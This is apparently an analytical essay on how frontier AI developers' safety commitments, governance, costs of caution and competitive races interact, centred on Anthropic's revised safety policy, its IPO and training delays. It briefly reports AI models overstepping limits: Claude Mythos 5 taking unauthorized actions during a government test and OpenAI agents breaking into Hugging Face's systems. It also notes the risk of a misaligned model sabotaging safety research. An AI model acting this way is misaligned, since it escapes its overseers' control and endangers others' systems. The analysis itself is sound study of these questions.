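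The argument that pausing alone is self-defeating is about long pauses. A developer with a three-month lead could stop for a month and still be ahead. Anthropic could have kept a limited promise, such as waiting up to two months for missing safeguards whatever its rivals did, but it entirely removed its unconditional promise to wait. Nine months later it delayed a training run on its own by at least six weeks, so it evidently didn't think every lone delay was self-defeating.

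Conditional promises create a further difficulty if several developers make them. When each waits for evidence that the others are careful, they may never slow down, even if all of them are willing to. To address this, Anthropic says developers should invest in showing outsiders how careful they are. That would help, but a developer that prefers to race can block the arrangement by withholding evidence about its own practices.

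### Was a binding promise broken?

Anthropic gave other reasons for the change. It said that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had passed a threshold, that the US government had become less interested in safety, and that a company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements for the highest levels. It cited a report by RAND, a research organization, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

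This last reason is hard to accept as it stands. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop if it didn't have the safeguards, and it could have kept that promise by stopping even if the safeguards were impossible to build. The promise was most useful in that case, because a developer doesn't need a policy to make it adopt precautions that are available and affordable.

The timing of the policy change also looks bad for Anthropic. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed an important threshold for automating AI research. But it said a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy that contained the threshold. However, crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing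 its own goals, and it published a report on that risk anyway.

Anthropic has a reasonable defense. It always expected to revise the policy, its board had the power to do so, and the 2024 version already accounted for careless rivals. It says the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless rivals continue, hasn't arisen yet. It also made the change openly. It could have kept the old promise and defined ASL-4 so loosely that any model would pass, but it said it rejected this option because it would have undermined the policy's spirit.

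Anthropic's commitment was never quite binding, since outsiders had no contract they could enforce, but calling it broken is closer to the truth. There is no public evidence that Anthropic trained a model the old rules would have forbidden. However, people who joined or trusted the company because it would stop training when those rules required it no longer have that assurance, and this was the most important of the original commitments. Anthropic kept the policy's name while diluting its content, in much the same sense as Fair Trade USA did when it admitted coffee plantations, although Anthropic strengthened its reporting at the same time.

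Customers don't seem to have minded the change. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was still growing rapidly in the autumn, so few can have left over it. In Klein and Leffler's model, the threat of losing customers keeps firms honest, but that threat was weak here.

### What other developers promise

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the rival.

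OpenAI's change is narrower than Anthropic's. OpenAI kept its rule and would relax it only after a rival releases a dangerous system, whereas Anthropic removed its rule in advance. But OpenAI's condition about overall risk gets easier to meet as more developers become careless, because a developer can truthfully say that a fifth dangerous system adds little risk when four are already on the market.

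Google DeepMind took a similar position in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025. The company described some of its protections as recommendations for the industry, because they would do society little good unless all relevant developers adopted them. It added that its own adoption of them might depend on what other developers did.

In the same month, Meta promised to stop developing any model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and whose risk it couldn't reduce. A rival can weaken this promise even though it has no clause about rivals, because Meta's model no longer "uniquely" enables a catastrophe once another company's model gives the same help.

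xAI set numerical limits in August 2025. Its models had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, and to be dishonest less than half of the time on a test of honesty. Those limits didn't depend on what rivals did, but a developer can easily afford to make an unconditional promise that asks so little.

| Developer | Commitment | Does it hold whatever rivals do? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keep its present weapons filters or better ones | Yes |
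| Anthropic | Publish regular Risk Reports | Yes |
| Anthropic | Delay a highly capable model until it has contained the risk | Only while it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic | Match careful rivals, delaying if necessary | Only if all relevant rivals are careful |
| Anthropic | Make models safe even from well-funded state-backed teams | Recommendation only |
| OpenAI | Put required safeguards in place for high-risk models | Adjustable if a rival releases a risky system |
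| Google DeepMind | Adopt the security levels it recommends | May depend on other developers |
| Meta | Stop work on a model that uniquely enables a catastrophe | In form, but rivals' models affect what is unique |
| xAI | Keep harmful answers and dishonesty below set rates | Yes |

"Yes" means only that the developer made no exception for rivals. Each of these companies can still rewrite its own framework.

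### Who could hold Anthropic to its purpose

If a company can rewrite its safety policy, the policy depends on who runs the company. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation does little to protect any particular promise, because its directors could have supported either version of the policy in good faith.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more specific powers. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who know about AI safety, national security, public policy or social enterprise. They hold a special class of stock. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, this stock originally let them elect one of five directors, with the number rising to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. They can now elect and remove a majority of the board, so in principle they could replace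 directors who abandoned the company's purpose.

The trust has less control over the safety policy itself. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Version 3.0 of the policy gave the trustees a veto over any Risk Report that relies heavily on rivals' behavior, but the board could later remove that veto without their consent. If the trustees objected, their only remaining option would be to replace directors, a drastic response to a change in the policy's wording.

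Critics have long doubted whether the trust could use even that power. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. The October 2026 share filing disclosed many of those details. Mowshowitz read the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Such a body might deal well with a dishonest executive but hesitate to decide that a model was too dangerous to train.

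The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes through a single share, which Anthropic issued to a company that the seven co-founders set up. Those votes let them elect the directors the trust doesn't choose. The share pays no dividends and can't earn the founders anything directly. Employees get a separate class of stock that votes only on certain limited matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes in all, only one of which was for sale.

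Anthropic's outside shareholders can't outvote its founders even if they all vote together, which protects the company from the kind of investor pressure that changed Etsy. But this also means shareholders couldn't stop the founders from dropping a precaution. The founders and employees also own a great deal of ordinary stock, so a costly precaution would hurt them most.

### The share sale

Anthropic's IPO closed on November 20, 2026. The company had planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but it offered 980 million at $83 (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million.

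Anthropic (2026) gives the final terms:

| Buyers | Shares | Votes | Total price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors in the public offering | 1,127 million | One per share | $93.5 billion |
| Seven business partners | 313 million | None, with minor legal exceptions | $26.0 billion |

Anthropic received $91.6 billion from the public offering and $26.0 billion from its partners, or $117.6 billion before fees. Existing shareholders kept the proceeds from about 24 million of the shares sold to the public. The $81.3 billion that CBS News reported on the first day of trading matches the 980 million shares alone. Adding the $117.6 billion to the $131 billion Anthropic already had brings its cash to about $249 billion, so its commitments to buy computing power are a little over three times that amount, rather than nearly four.

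The new public shareholders bought about 6 percent of the company but hold only about 3 percent of the votes, because the founders' share carries 50.1 percent. Excluding the partners' non-voting stock raises the public shareholders' portion slightly. Investors still paid more than Anthropic had first asked, perhaps because they trusted the founders or wanted a share of the growth.

Shareholders without much voting power can still influence a company that needs to sell more stock. Anthropic will probably want to raise more money to pay for computing power, and a low share price would make that more expensive and the company's stock less attractive to staff. So far there is little sign that investors punish caution. Nolan reports that the shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened on the day Anthropic announced the training delay. But rumors were also circulating then that Anthropic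 had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

The seven partners are AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Most of them make chips or other parts for AI computers, and they earn more when Anthropic trains bigger models sooner. Google also develops rival models. The partners can't vote against a precaution, but Anthropic would find it hard to ignore the companies that supply its computing power.

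### How OpenAI's structure compares

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm to raise money. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. At the time, the foundation owned about 26 percent of the corporation, and Microsoft owned about 27 percent.

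The foundation therefore gains when OpenAI's shares rise, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no stake in the company they oversee. The foundation's money is meant for charity, but a charity can still want a larger endowment. Almost all of the corporation's directors also sat on the foundation's board, so that board would largely have been supervising its own members.

On paper, OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty than Anthropic's. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed OpenAI's restructuring and agreed not to oppose it after the company accepted conditions. On safety and security questions, its directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns. A safety committee at the foundation can also stop a model's release. Directors could still argue that the mission requires OpenAI to keep up with its rivals, much as Anthropic argued in February. But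 if they ignored the conditions altogether, the two attorneys general could act even though they are not shareholders.

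## What caution costs at the frontier

Directors need to know how much a precaution would take from the company before they can weigh it against keeping up with rivals. Caution can take staff, money and time, and it can lead a frontier developer to turn away business or withhold finished models from sale. Developers publish some figures for staff and time but hardly any for lost sales.

### Staff, refusals and unsold models

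Besides promising money for outside evaluation, Anthropic has assigned staff who could have been improving its models to safety work. Starting in April 2026, it moved about 150 product engineers to security work, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Nolan reports that in November the company was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that dozens had already moved.

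If each of those 250 people costs $1 million a year, an invented figure, the total is $250 million, or about 0.4 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. The larger loss is probably the training research these people no longer do, whose value an outsider can't estimate.

Refusals cost a developer money when a filter blocks a harmless request and the customer tries another model. There seem to be no published figures for sales lost this way. Refusing a whole category of work, as Anthropic did with autonomous weapons, can lose a customer altogether.

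Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and limited its own staff's use of one frontier model pending more tests. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that models already on sale are unaffected. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 came out on November 9, so by the end of the month customers had missed little. The pause will cost more if it lasts, because Anthropic has already paid to train any model it holds back, and rivals keep releasing theirs.

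### How much safety a lead can buy

Developers worry most about losing time to caution, because their rivals are so close. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a well-known model of this problem, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates its rules. Several teams race to build an AI that will transform the world. Each team has an ability, which represents its talent and money, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI avoids a disaster if the team wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

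Suppose the best team has an ability of 0.8 and the next best 0.5, and each thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. The second team would then take almost any risk to win. If it takes no precautions, it scores 0.5. The leader must score at least as much, so its safety level can be no higher than its lead, 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The leader wins, but the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

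The leader can be more cautious if losing isn't so bad. If each team values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6. The second team could win by cutting its own safety below 0.3, but it has no reason to, because it values a 30 percent chance of winning safely no more than a 60 percent chance that the leader wins safely. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the share of the prize that a team loses by coming second, up to a maximum of 1. A windfall clause, in which developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits, is meant to make coming second less bad.

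Adding teams makes the race more dangerous, because someone is then more likely to be just behind the leader. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger also rises when teams know more about one another's abilities. The table gives the average risk of disaster, assuming that abilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and that losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

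| Teams | Nobody knows any team's ability | Everybody knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

A team that knows it is slightly behind can see exactly how much caution it must give up to win, while a team that doesn't know its position can't tell whether cutting precautions would change the result. The range of skill also matters. If abilities ranged from 0 to 2, the risk with five uninformed teams would fall from 80 to 60 percent, because cutting corners would decide the race less often.

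These percentages aren't forecasts, because they follow from an extreme assumption about how much teams hate losing, and nobody knows how much a month of work improves safety. But the basic result applies quite well to frontier developers, who can test one another's public models within days of release. A developer that is three months ahead can spend up to three months on precautions and still finish first, but one that is level with its rivals can't spend any time on them without falling behind.

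### When slowing down can last

The teams in Armstrong's model choose once and never see what the others do next, whereas real developers can slow down, watch their rivals and speed up again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety research advances in the meantime, and the risk of a disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

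If the risk is low enough, both firms race indefinitely. If it is high enough, racing can't last. At risk levels in between, racing and slowing down are both stable, so each firm does what it expects its rival to do. Patience and faster safety research both favor restraint. But even if safety research kept up with almost the fastest possible development, two firms that expected each other to race could still race.

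*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities. This seems to contradict Armstrong's result. The results probably differ because a team in a single race can use knowledge of its rivals only to decide how much to skimp on safety, while a team in a continuing race can also notice when a rival abandons restraint and respond. Developers who want to slow down together therefore need information about one another's unreleased work, which public benchmarks don't cover.

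Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask more generally when firms will bear the cost of caution. Customers, courts and regulators already give a firm some reason to be careful, and competition rewards safety where they can punish carelessness. Beyond that, firms have a collective action problem. A firm is readier to be careful if:

- it trusts the others to be careful too;
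- everyone gains a lot when all are careful;
- it loses little by being careful alone;
- it gains little by exploiting a careful rival;
- everyone suffers when nobody is careful.

Askell and colleagues suggest correcting false beliefs about AI development, sharing research on common problems, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding firms that meet safety standards. Frontier AI developers do badly at sharing research and opening their work to oversight. Caution can be expensive for a developer that is a few months ahead and acts alone, because a rival that carries on can take its customers.

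A developer with a bigger lead gives up less by pausing alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries, each with a safety level of 0.85 if it races and 1 if it pauses. With a moderate amount of luck in the race, a leader whose lead is just large enough that a pause would erase it wins 73 percent of the time if both countries race and 50 percent if it pauses alone. If the winner's own caution determines the risk of disaster, the leader still does better by pausing as long as it loses less than about 38 percent of the prize by coming second. A government might be able to accept second place, but a company that has to pay for $800 billion of computing power may not.

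*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people were much more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. They were playing a game set out in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development for an average of nine rounds. Unsafe development always earns more in the current round, but each unsafe choice raises the chance that the company loses everything at the end. A real developer has even less reason to hold back than a player who bears the whole risk, because it would share that risk with everybody else.

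### Six weeks or three days

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and it says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. A six-week delay would use up 46 percent of a three-month lead.

Yet Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but it is still a small fraction of six weeks.

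A six-week delay to one Anthropic training run can push back the arrival of dangerously capable AI by only two to three days, because that arrival depends on all the research going on in the meantime, and most of it continues. Anthropic's researchers can still run smaller experiments, with help from their existing models, and any improvement they find will go into the big run when it starts.

The amount of research lost can be much smaller than the delay. Suppose the new model, once trained, would make Anthropic's research 6 percent faster. If it arrives 42 days late, Anthropic does 42 days of research at the old speed and loses 0.06 × 42 = 2.5 days' worth of work. This calculation is much cruder than the AI Futures Project's model, but it gives a similar answer. If the new model were going to double the speed of research, the same delay would lose 42 days' worth of work, which would take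 three weeks to make up at the new speed. A pause of fixed length therefore delays research more as AI takes over more of the work.

Rivals also limit how much extra time one company can give the world by pausing. If Anthropic is three months ahead and stops for a year, a rival will reach the same capabilities in about three months.

Customers will notice the delay more than the forecasters do. A model that starts training six weeks late will probably go on sale late too, although Amodei expects smaller-scale research to recover "some (but far from all)" of the time. If it recovered a third, the model would be four weeks late, which is about 31 percent of a three-month lead. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic sells about $7.8 billion in six weeks. If its best model trailed a rival's for those six weeks and 5 percent of sales went elsewhere, Anthropic would lose about $390 million in sales.

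A delay can also help by giving people time to work on safety. A hundred people working on security and alignment for six weeks do about eleven and a half person-years of work. If they make the weights much harder to steal, the delay could be well worth it, even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day they would have otherwise.

Some people doubt that Anthropic gave up anything by pausing. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. The question is fair, since Anthropic had released two models on November 9. Another reader replied that a fake pause would be so flagrant that someone would blow the whistle. Senior staff's moves also suggest a real change of plan, and the METR team inside Anthropic could find out whether there was one.

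OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks in August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that it reported in late July, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a British government test. Because both companies paused, each fell behind less than it would have by pausing alone. But both were responding to accidents, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

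In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Irving (2026) proposes that one company pause on its own as a trial. It would stop its frontier training runs, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if rivals didn't follow. The company would lose no more time than the trial lasted, and the product work would earn some of the money back. Irving also argues that a company may find it easier to stop than to promise to stop if others do, because keeping that promise means acting on ambiguous evidence about what rivals are doing. Anthropic's current safety policy relies on promises of that kind.

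### Waiting before using a new model

In what it calls an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capabilities research. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build the next ones. Amodei wants legislation to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Lifland expects the fourteen-day wait to have a larger effect than the six-week delay if Anthropic keeps it up, because the wait applies to every new model. Each wait also slows the research that produces the next model, so the delays add up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

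| Step | Milestone it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
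| 60-day wait for every model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for every model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait for every model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

The two sets of estimates come from the same model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Gould and Bostock explain that even the longer wait gains only four months because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. They contrast this with Amodei's hope that slowing down could gain an extra year or two.

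The mathematician Häggström (2026) does a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If AI gets beyond human control after six more generations of Claude, and all work stops during each 14-day wait, the waits delay that loss of control by 6 × 14 = 84 days. That is more than twice Gould and Bostock's 37 days, mainly because in their model, research continues during the wait. Häggström considers even 84 days pitiful and thinks Anthropic should adopt longer waits whatever its rivals do.

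This criticism is fair if the aim is to buy time. But going two weeks without its best research assistant after every training run isn't a trivial disadvantage for Anthropic, especially if its rivals use theirs from the first day. If developers are three months apart, two weeks is about 15 percent of the gap.

### Has Anthropic given up revenue or its lead?

Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He is in a good position to know, but he also has an interest in promoting the company.

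The best example of a lost lead is Anthropic's decision to hold back the first version of Claude. *Time* reported in 2024 that the company had finished training it in the summer of 2022 and delayed its release, partly for fear of setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Claude didn't go on general release until the following March. ChatGPT is still far more popular with the public than Claude. Being first is only part of the reason, and Anthropic couldn't have known how popular chatbots would become, but it probably gave up a great deal by waiting.

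Anthropic's refusal to allow unrestricted military use is also strong evidence, because the company kept to it after the government told agencies to stop buying from the company. The November delay will probably cost money, but no revenue has been lost so far because the model would not have been on sale yet. The summer's training pause is weaker evidence for Amodei's claim, since it followed incidents that any developer would have found hard to ignore.

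Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice. That seems about right. Amodei's claim is true of some decisions, but that is little help in predicting the next one, when more money will be at stake.

Rules on keeping customers' data might also lose a developer business. A developer that stores conversations can check them for signs of misuse, but some businesses don't want a supplier to hold their data at all. Mowshowitz gave data retention as one of several reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter. It may have cost Anthropic sales, but there seems to be no count of customers who left over it.

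### How closely the others follow

A company that gives up part of its lead has to worry about free models as well as direct competitors. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) used Artificial Analysis's benchmark scores to calculate that on December 3 the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best downloadable American model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. These results are compatible with Amodei's statement that the gap for Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, though his wording suggests a more comfortable lead.

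The gap depends on the task. In October, Epoch AI, a research group, put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. Benchmarks may also overstate the ability of a model whose developer prepared it for them. But if the gap is roughly three months, a six-week delay could let a free model close half the distance to Anthropic's best one, and customers who dislike Claude's price or refusals will have an alternative.

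A small gap also limits how much a filter can protect the public. When Anthropic blocks help with a dangerous task, the protection lasts only until someone can get the same help from a model that runs on a private computer, where no company can watch for misuse or close the account. On Raschka's figures, that might take only a few months. The delay is useful if governments and hospitals use it to prepare, but Anthropic pays for the filter for as long as it sells the model.

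According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's share filing, the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement. The filing may exaggerate the danger, because a company has to warn investors about anything that might go wrong. But that expectation fits the evidence that business customers choose models for their capability.

The filing also describes a risk in having AI build AI. Anthropic's models write a growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. Nolan reports the company's warning that a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into later models. The 14-day wait is a precaution against this kind of danger, but it also slows the process on which Anthropic says its business depends. That may be why the company is starting with 14 days rather than 60.

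### A developer with nothing to sell

Safe Superintelligence tried to avoid these costs by staying out of the market, since a company without customers can't lose any by delaying a model or refusing a request. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced that its first and only product would be a safe superintelligence, and that this would shield its work from short-term commercial pressure.

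By April 2025 the company had raised about $3 billion, and its latest backers valued it at $32 billion although it had never sold anything. But Gross left for Meta that summer. In November 2025, Sutskever told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the plan to go straight to superintelligence might change, partly because people need to see powerful AI in use to understand it.

In December 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Safe Superintelligence could have a better unreleased system, but its $3 billion in funding is less than half a percent of what Anthropic has promised to spend on computing power. A developer without sales would need either a much cheaper way to build advanced AI or investors willing to put in far more money and wait. Those investors would also have to trust that the developer was being cautious, because outsiders would have no model to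 test.

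## Staff, and whether rivals copy careful practices

Employees, like customers and investors, can help cover the cost of a developer's caution. If they share the company's purpose, they may accept less pay than a rival would offer, or work harder than they otherwise would. They can also check more easily than customers whether the company is being careful. An engineer at Anthropic will probably notice if colleagues stop running the safety tests, while an insurer that uses Claude has to rely on METR or a press release.

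### Working for less

In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker named the lowest payment, up to 30 cents, they would accept for a one-minute task. A random draw then set the payment, and only workers whose minimum was no higher than that got the job, so nobody could gain by misstating their minimum.

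Some of the 434 workers first read that the employer gave 1 percent of its profits to charity. They asked for 14.0 cents on average, while the others asked for 15.8 cents. Chance could only just explain that 11 percent gap, but the effect was much clearer among workers with perfect ratings from past employers. Without the message, these workers asked for about 7 cents more than everyone else, and the message reduced that difference by about 6 cents.

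In a second experiment, a real start-up advertised data-entry work on Elance, a site for freelancers, and received 79 usable bids. Applicants who read that the company wanted to be socially responsible bid $73.10 on average, against $130.59 for the rest. A few very high bids account for much of the difference, and without the top and bottom 2 percent of bids, the message lowered bids by about $33. The message also mentioned excellent customer service, so some applicants may have bid less just because the company sounded well run.

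For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a data-entry firm and advertised jobs in 12 American cities. More than 1,100 people replied, and each received a letter offering either $11 or $15 an hour, chosen at random. Some letters included four extra sentences explaining that the firm worked for charities at cost. Those sentences raised applications by about 24 percent. The higher wage raised them by about 32 percent, but cost the firm another $4 an hour.

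The workers the charity message attracted were also faster and more accurate, which made each unit of their work about 25 percent cheaper. Hedblom and colleagues estimate that a firm with more than 411 such workers could spend $1 million a year on good causes, about $2,400 per worker, and recover all of it through better recruits.

Savings like these could matter to an AI developer. In an invented example, a developer with 5,000 employees who each cost $1 million a year would save $500 million a year if they all accepted 10 percent less than they could get elsewhere. That is more than the $390 million in sales that Anthropic might lose by trailing a rival for six weeks.

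It is unclear whether AI researchers would accept such a cut, because the jobs in these experiments lasted between a minute and a few weeks, and workers gave up very little by turning one down. The workers may also have had selfish motives. Burbano found that those who took the charity program as a sign that the employer would treat them well asked for about 3 or 4 cents less than those who didn't. A careless developer could appeal to that motive by treating its staff well. But *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good* (Burbano, 2019) reports a later experiment in which a message about charity made people more willing to do extra work. People who already cared about others responded most, so self-interest and concern for others probably both play a part.

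A good cause can also make people behave worse. List and Momeni hired more than 1,500 workers for *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* and found that 24 percent more of them shirked when the firm promoted its social responsibility. They suggest that people who feel they are doing good allow themselves to cheat a little elsewhere. Someone who feels virtuous about joining a careful AI company might likewise ask fewer awkward questions there, though nobody has tested this.

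### Why people stay at Anthropic

The best-known figures on AI developers' staff come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers. Of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023, 80 percent were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The figure was 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Fortune (2025) reports that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. The ratio for Google DeepMind was almost 11 to 1.

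Purpose can't explain much of the difference between 80 and 78 percent. It might explain more of OpenAI's lower figure, but OpenAI's board also briefly fired Sam Altman during that period, in November 2023. If the ratios count moves, they also partly reflect company size. When one company has four times as many engineers as another and each loses the same fraction to the other, the ratio is four to one. SignalFire called the scale of the shift striking but said some of it was expected, because Anthropic was "the hot new startup". Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) adds that Anthropic and OpenAI were too small and too young to judge their retention with confidence.

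The summer of 2025 was a better test of whether people stayed for the salary. Meta was making enormous offers to researchers at rival developers, and Amodei refused to match them because this would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta hadn't approached. OODA Loop reported him as saying that employees were staying anyway, which suggests that something other than salary was keeping them.

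Employees who turned Meta down may have done so because of their Anthropic shares. Dubach gives the company's valuation as $183 billion in September 2025, and by November 2026 it had risen about eightfold, to $1.5 trillion. Each share gained less than that because the company issued new ones. We can't tell from a refusal alone whether an employee stayed out of concern for humanity or to keep her stock. Researchers also like to work with the best models and plenty of computing power, and Anthropic could offer both.

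The 2025 figures also cover very few of Anthropic's current employees. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*, the investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been there for about nine months. A company that doubled its staff in nine months without losing anyone would have the same median, so the estimate doesn't show that people are leaving. But if Kedrosky is right, about half of the staff joined after, or not long before, February, when Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to stop. Anthropic was already one of the most valuable companies in the world when they joined, and they probably care less about its purpose than the first few hundred employees did.

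SignalFire (2026) finds that frontier developers now employ much the same mix of staff as big technology companies, with large sales, finance and recruiting departments. Salespeople are less likely than safety researchers to know whether the company has skipped a test, though they may care as much about catastrophic risk.

### Recruits as messengers

Amodei believes recruits can change other companies too, by telling the ones they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says this works "almost without fail" and compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand. Customers and the press, he adds, sometimes have the same effect. He also expects rivals to adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and the public to oversee AI better once developers publish detailed analyses of the risks.

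Hiring is the most convincing part of this theory, because researchers are scarce and a company knows when one has turned it down. But whether a rival copies a practice to win recruits back depends on what the practice costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that each lost researcher costs a rival $5 million. A practice that costs $20 million a year is then worth copying if it wins back more than four researchers a year. A delay that costs $390 million in sales would have to win back more than 78. Competition for recruits should therefore spread cheap practices but rarely expensive ones.

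Amodei doesn't name the practices that spread this way, and he is hardly a neutral witness. Publication dates are a more independent test.

| Practice | Early examples | Who followed | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long safety report on a new model | OpenAI, March 2023 | Anthropic, July 2023 | Researchers had long asked for such reports |
| Published rules for a model's behavior | OpenAI (extracts), February 2023; Anthropic's constitution, May 2023 | OpenAI (fuller version), May 2024 | Complaints about political bias |
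| Safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024; Meta, February 2025 | Government summits |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI, promised September 2026, pilot in November | The Hugging Face incident |

Safety frameworks look like the best example of Amodei's theory, but a government request and a summit deadline may also explain why rivals followed Anthropic in publishing them. Britain had asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before a summit in November 2023. At a second summit, in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before a third in February 2025. Meta published its framework that month, so the deadline explains its timing better than the loss of recruits does. OpenAI acted too early for the 2024 promise to be the reason. It may have been copying Anthropic, answering the British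 request or finishing something it had already begun.

If losing recruits were the main reason companies copied Anthropic, the company that lost the most people to it should have copied it first. SignalFire's ratios suggest that was Google DeepMind, but OpenAI published a framework five months before DeepMind did. I don't put much weight on this comparison because the ratios come from a later period.

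Anthropic wasn't always the first to adopt careful practices. OpenAI published a long safety report with GPT-4 four months before Anthropic published one for Claude 2. A race to the top can have several leaders, but if practices spread in both directions, it's harder to argue that the industry would have been much less careful without Anthropic. It is too early to say whether the regular Risk Reports that Anthropic promised in February 2026 will become standard.

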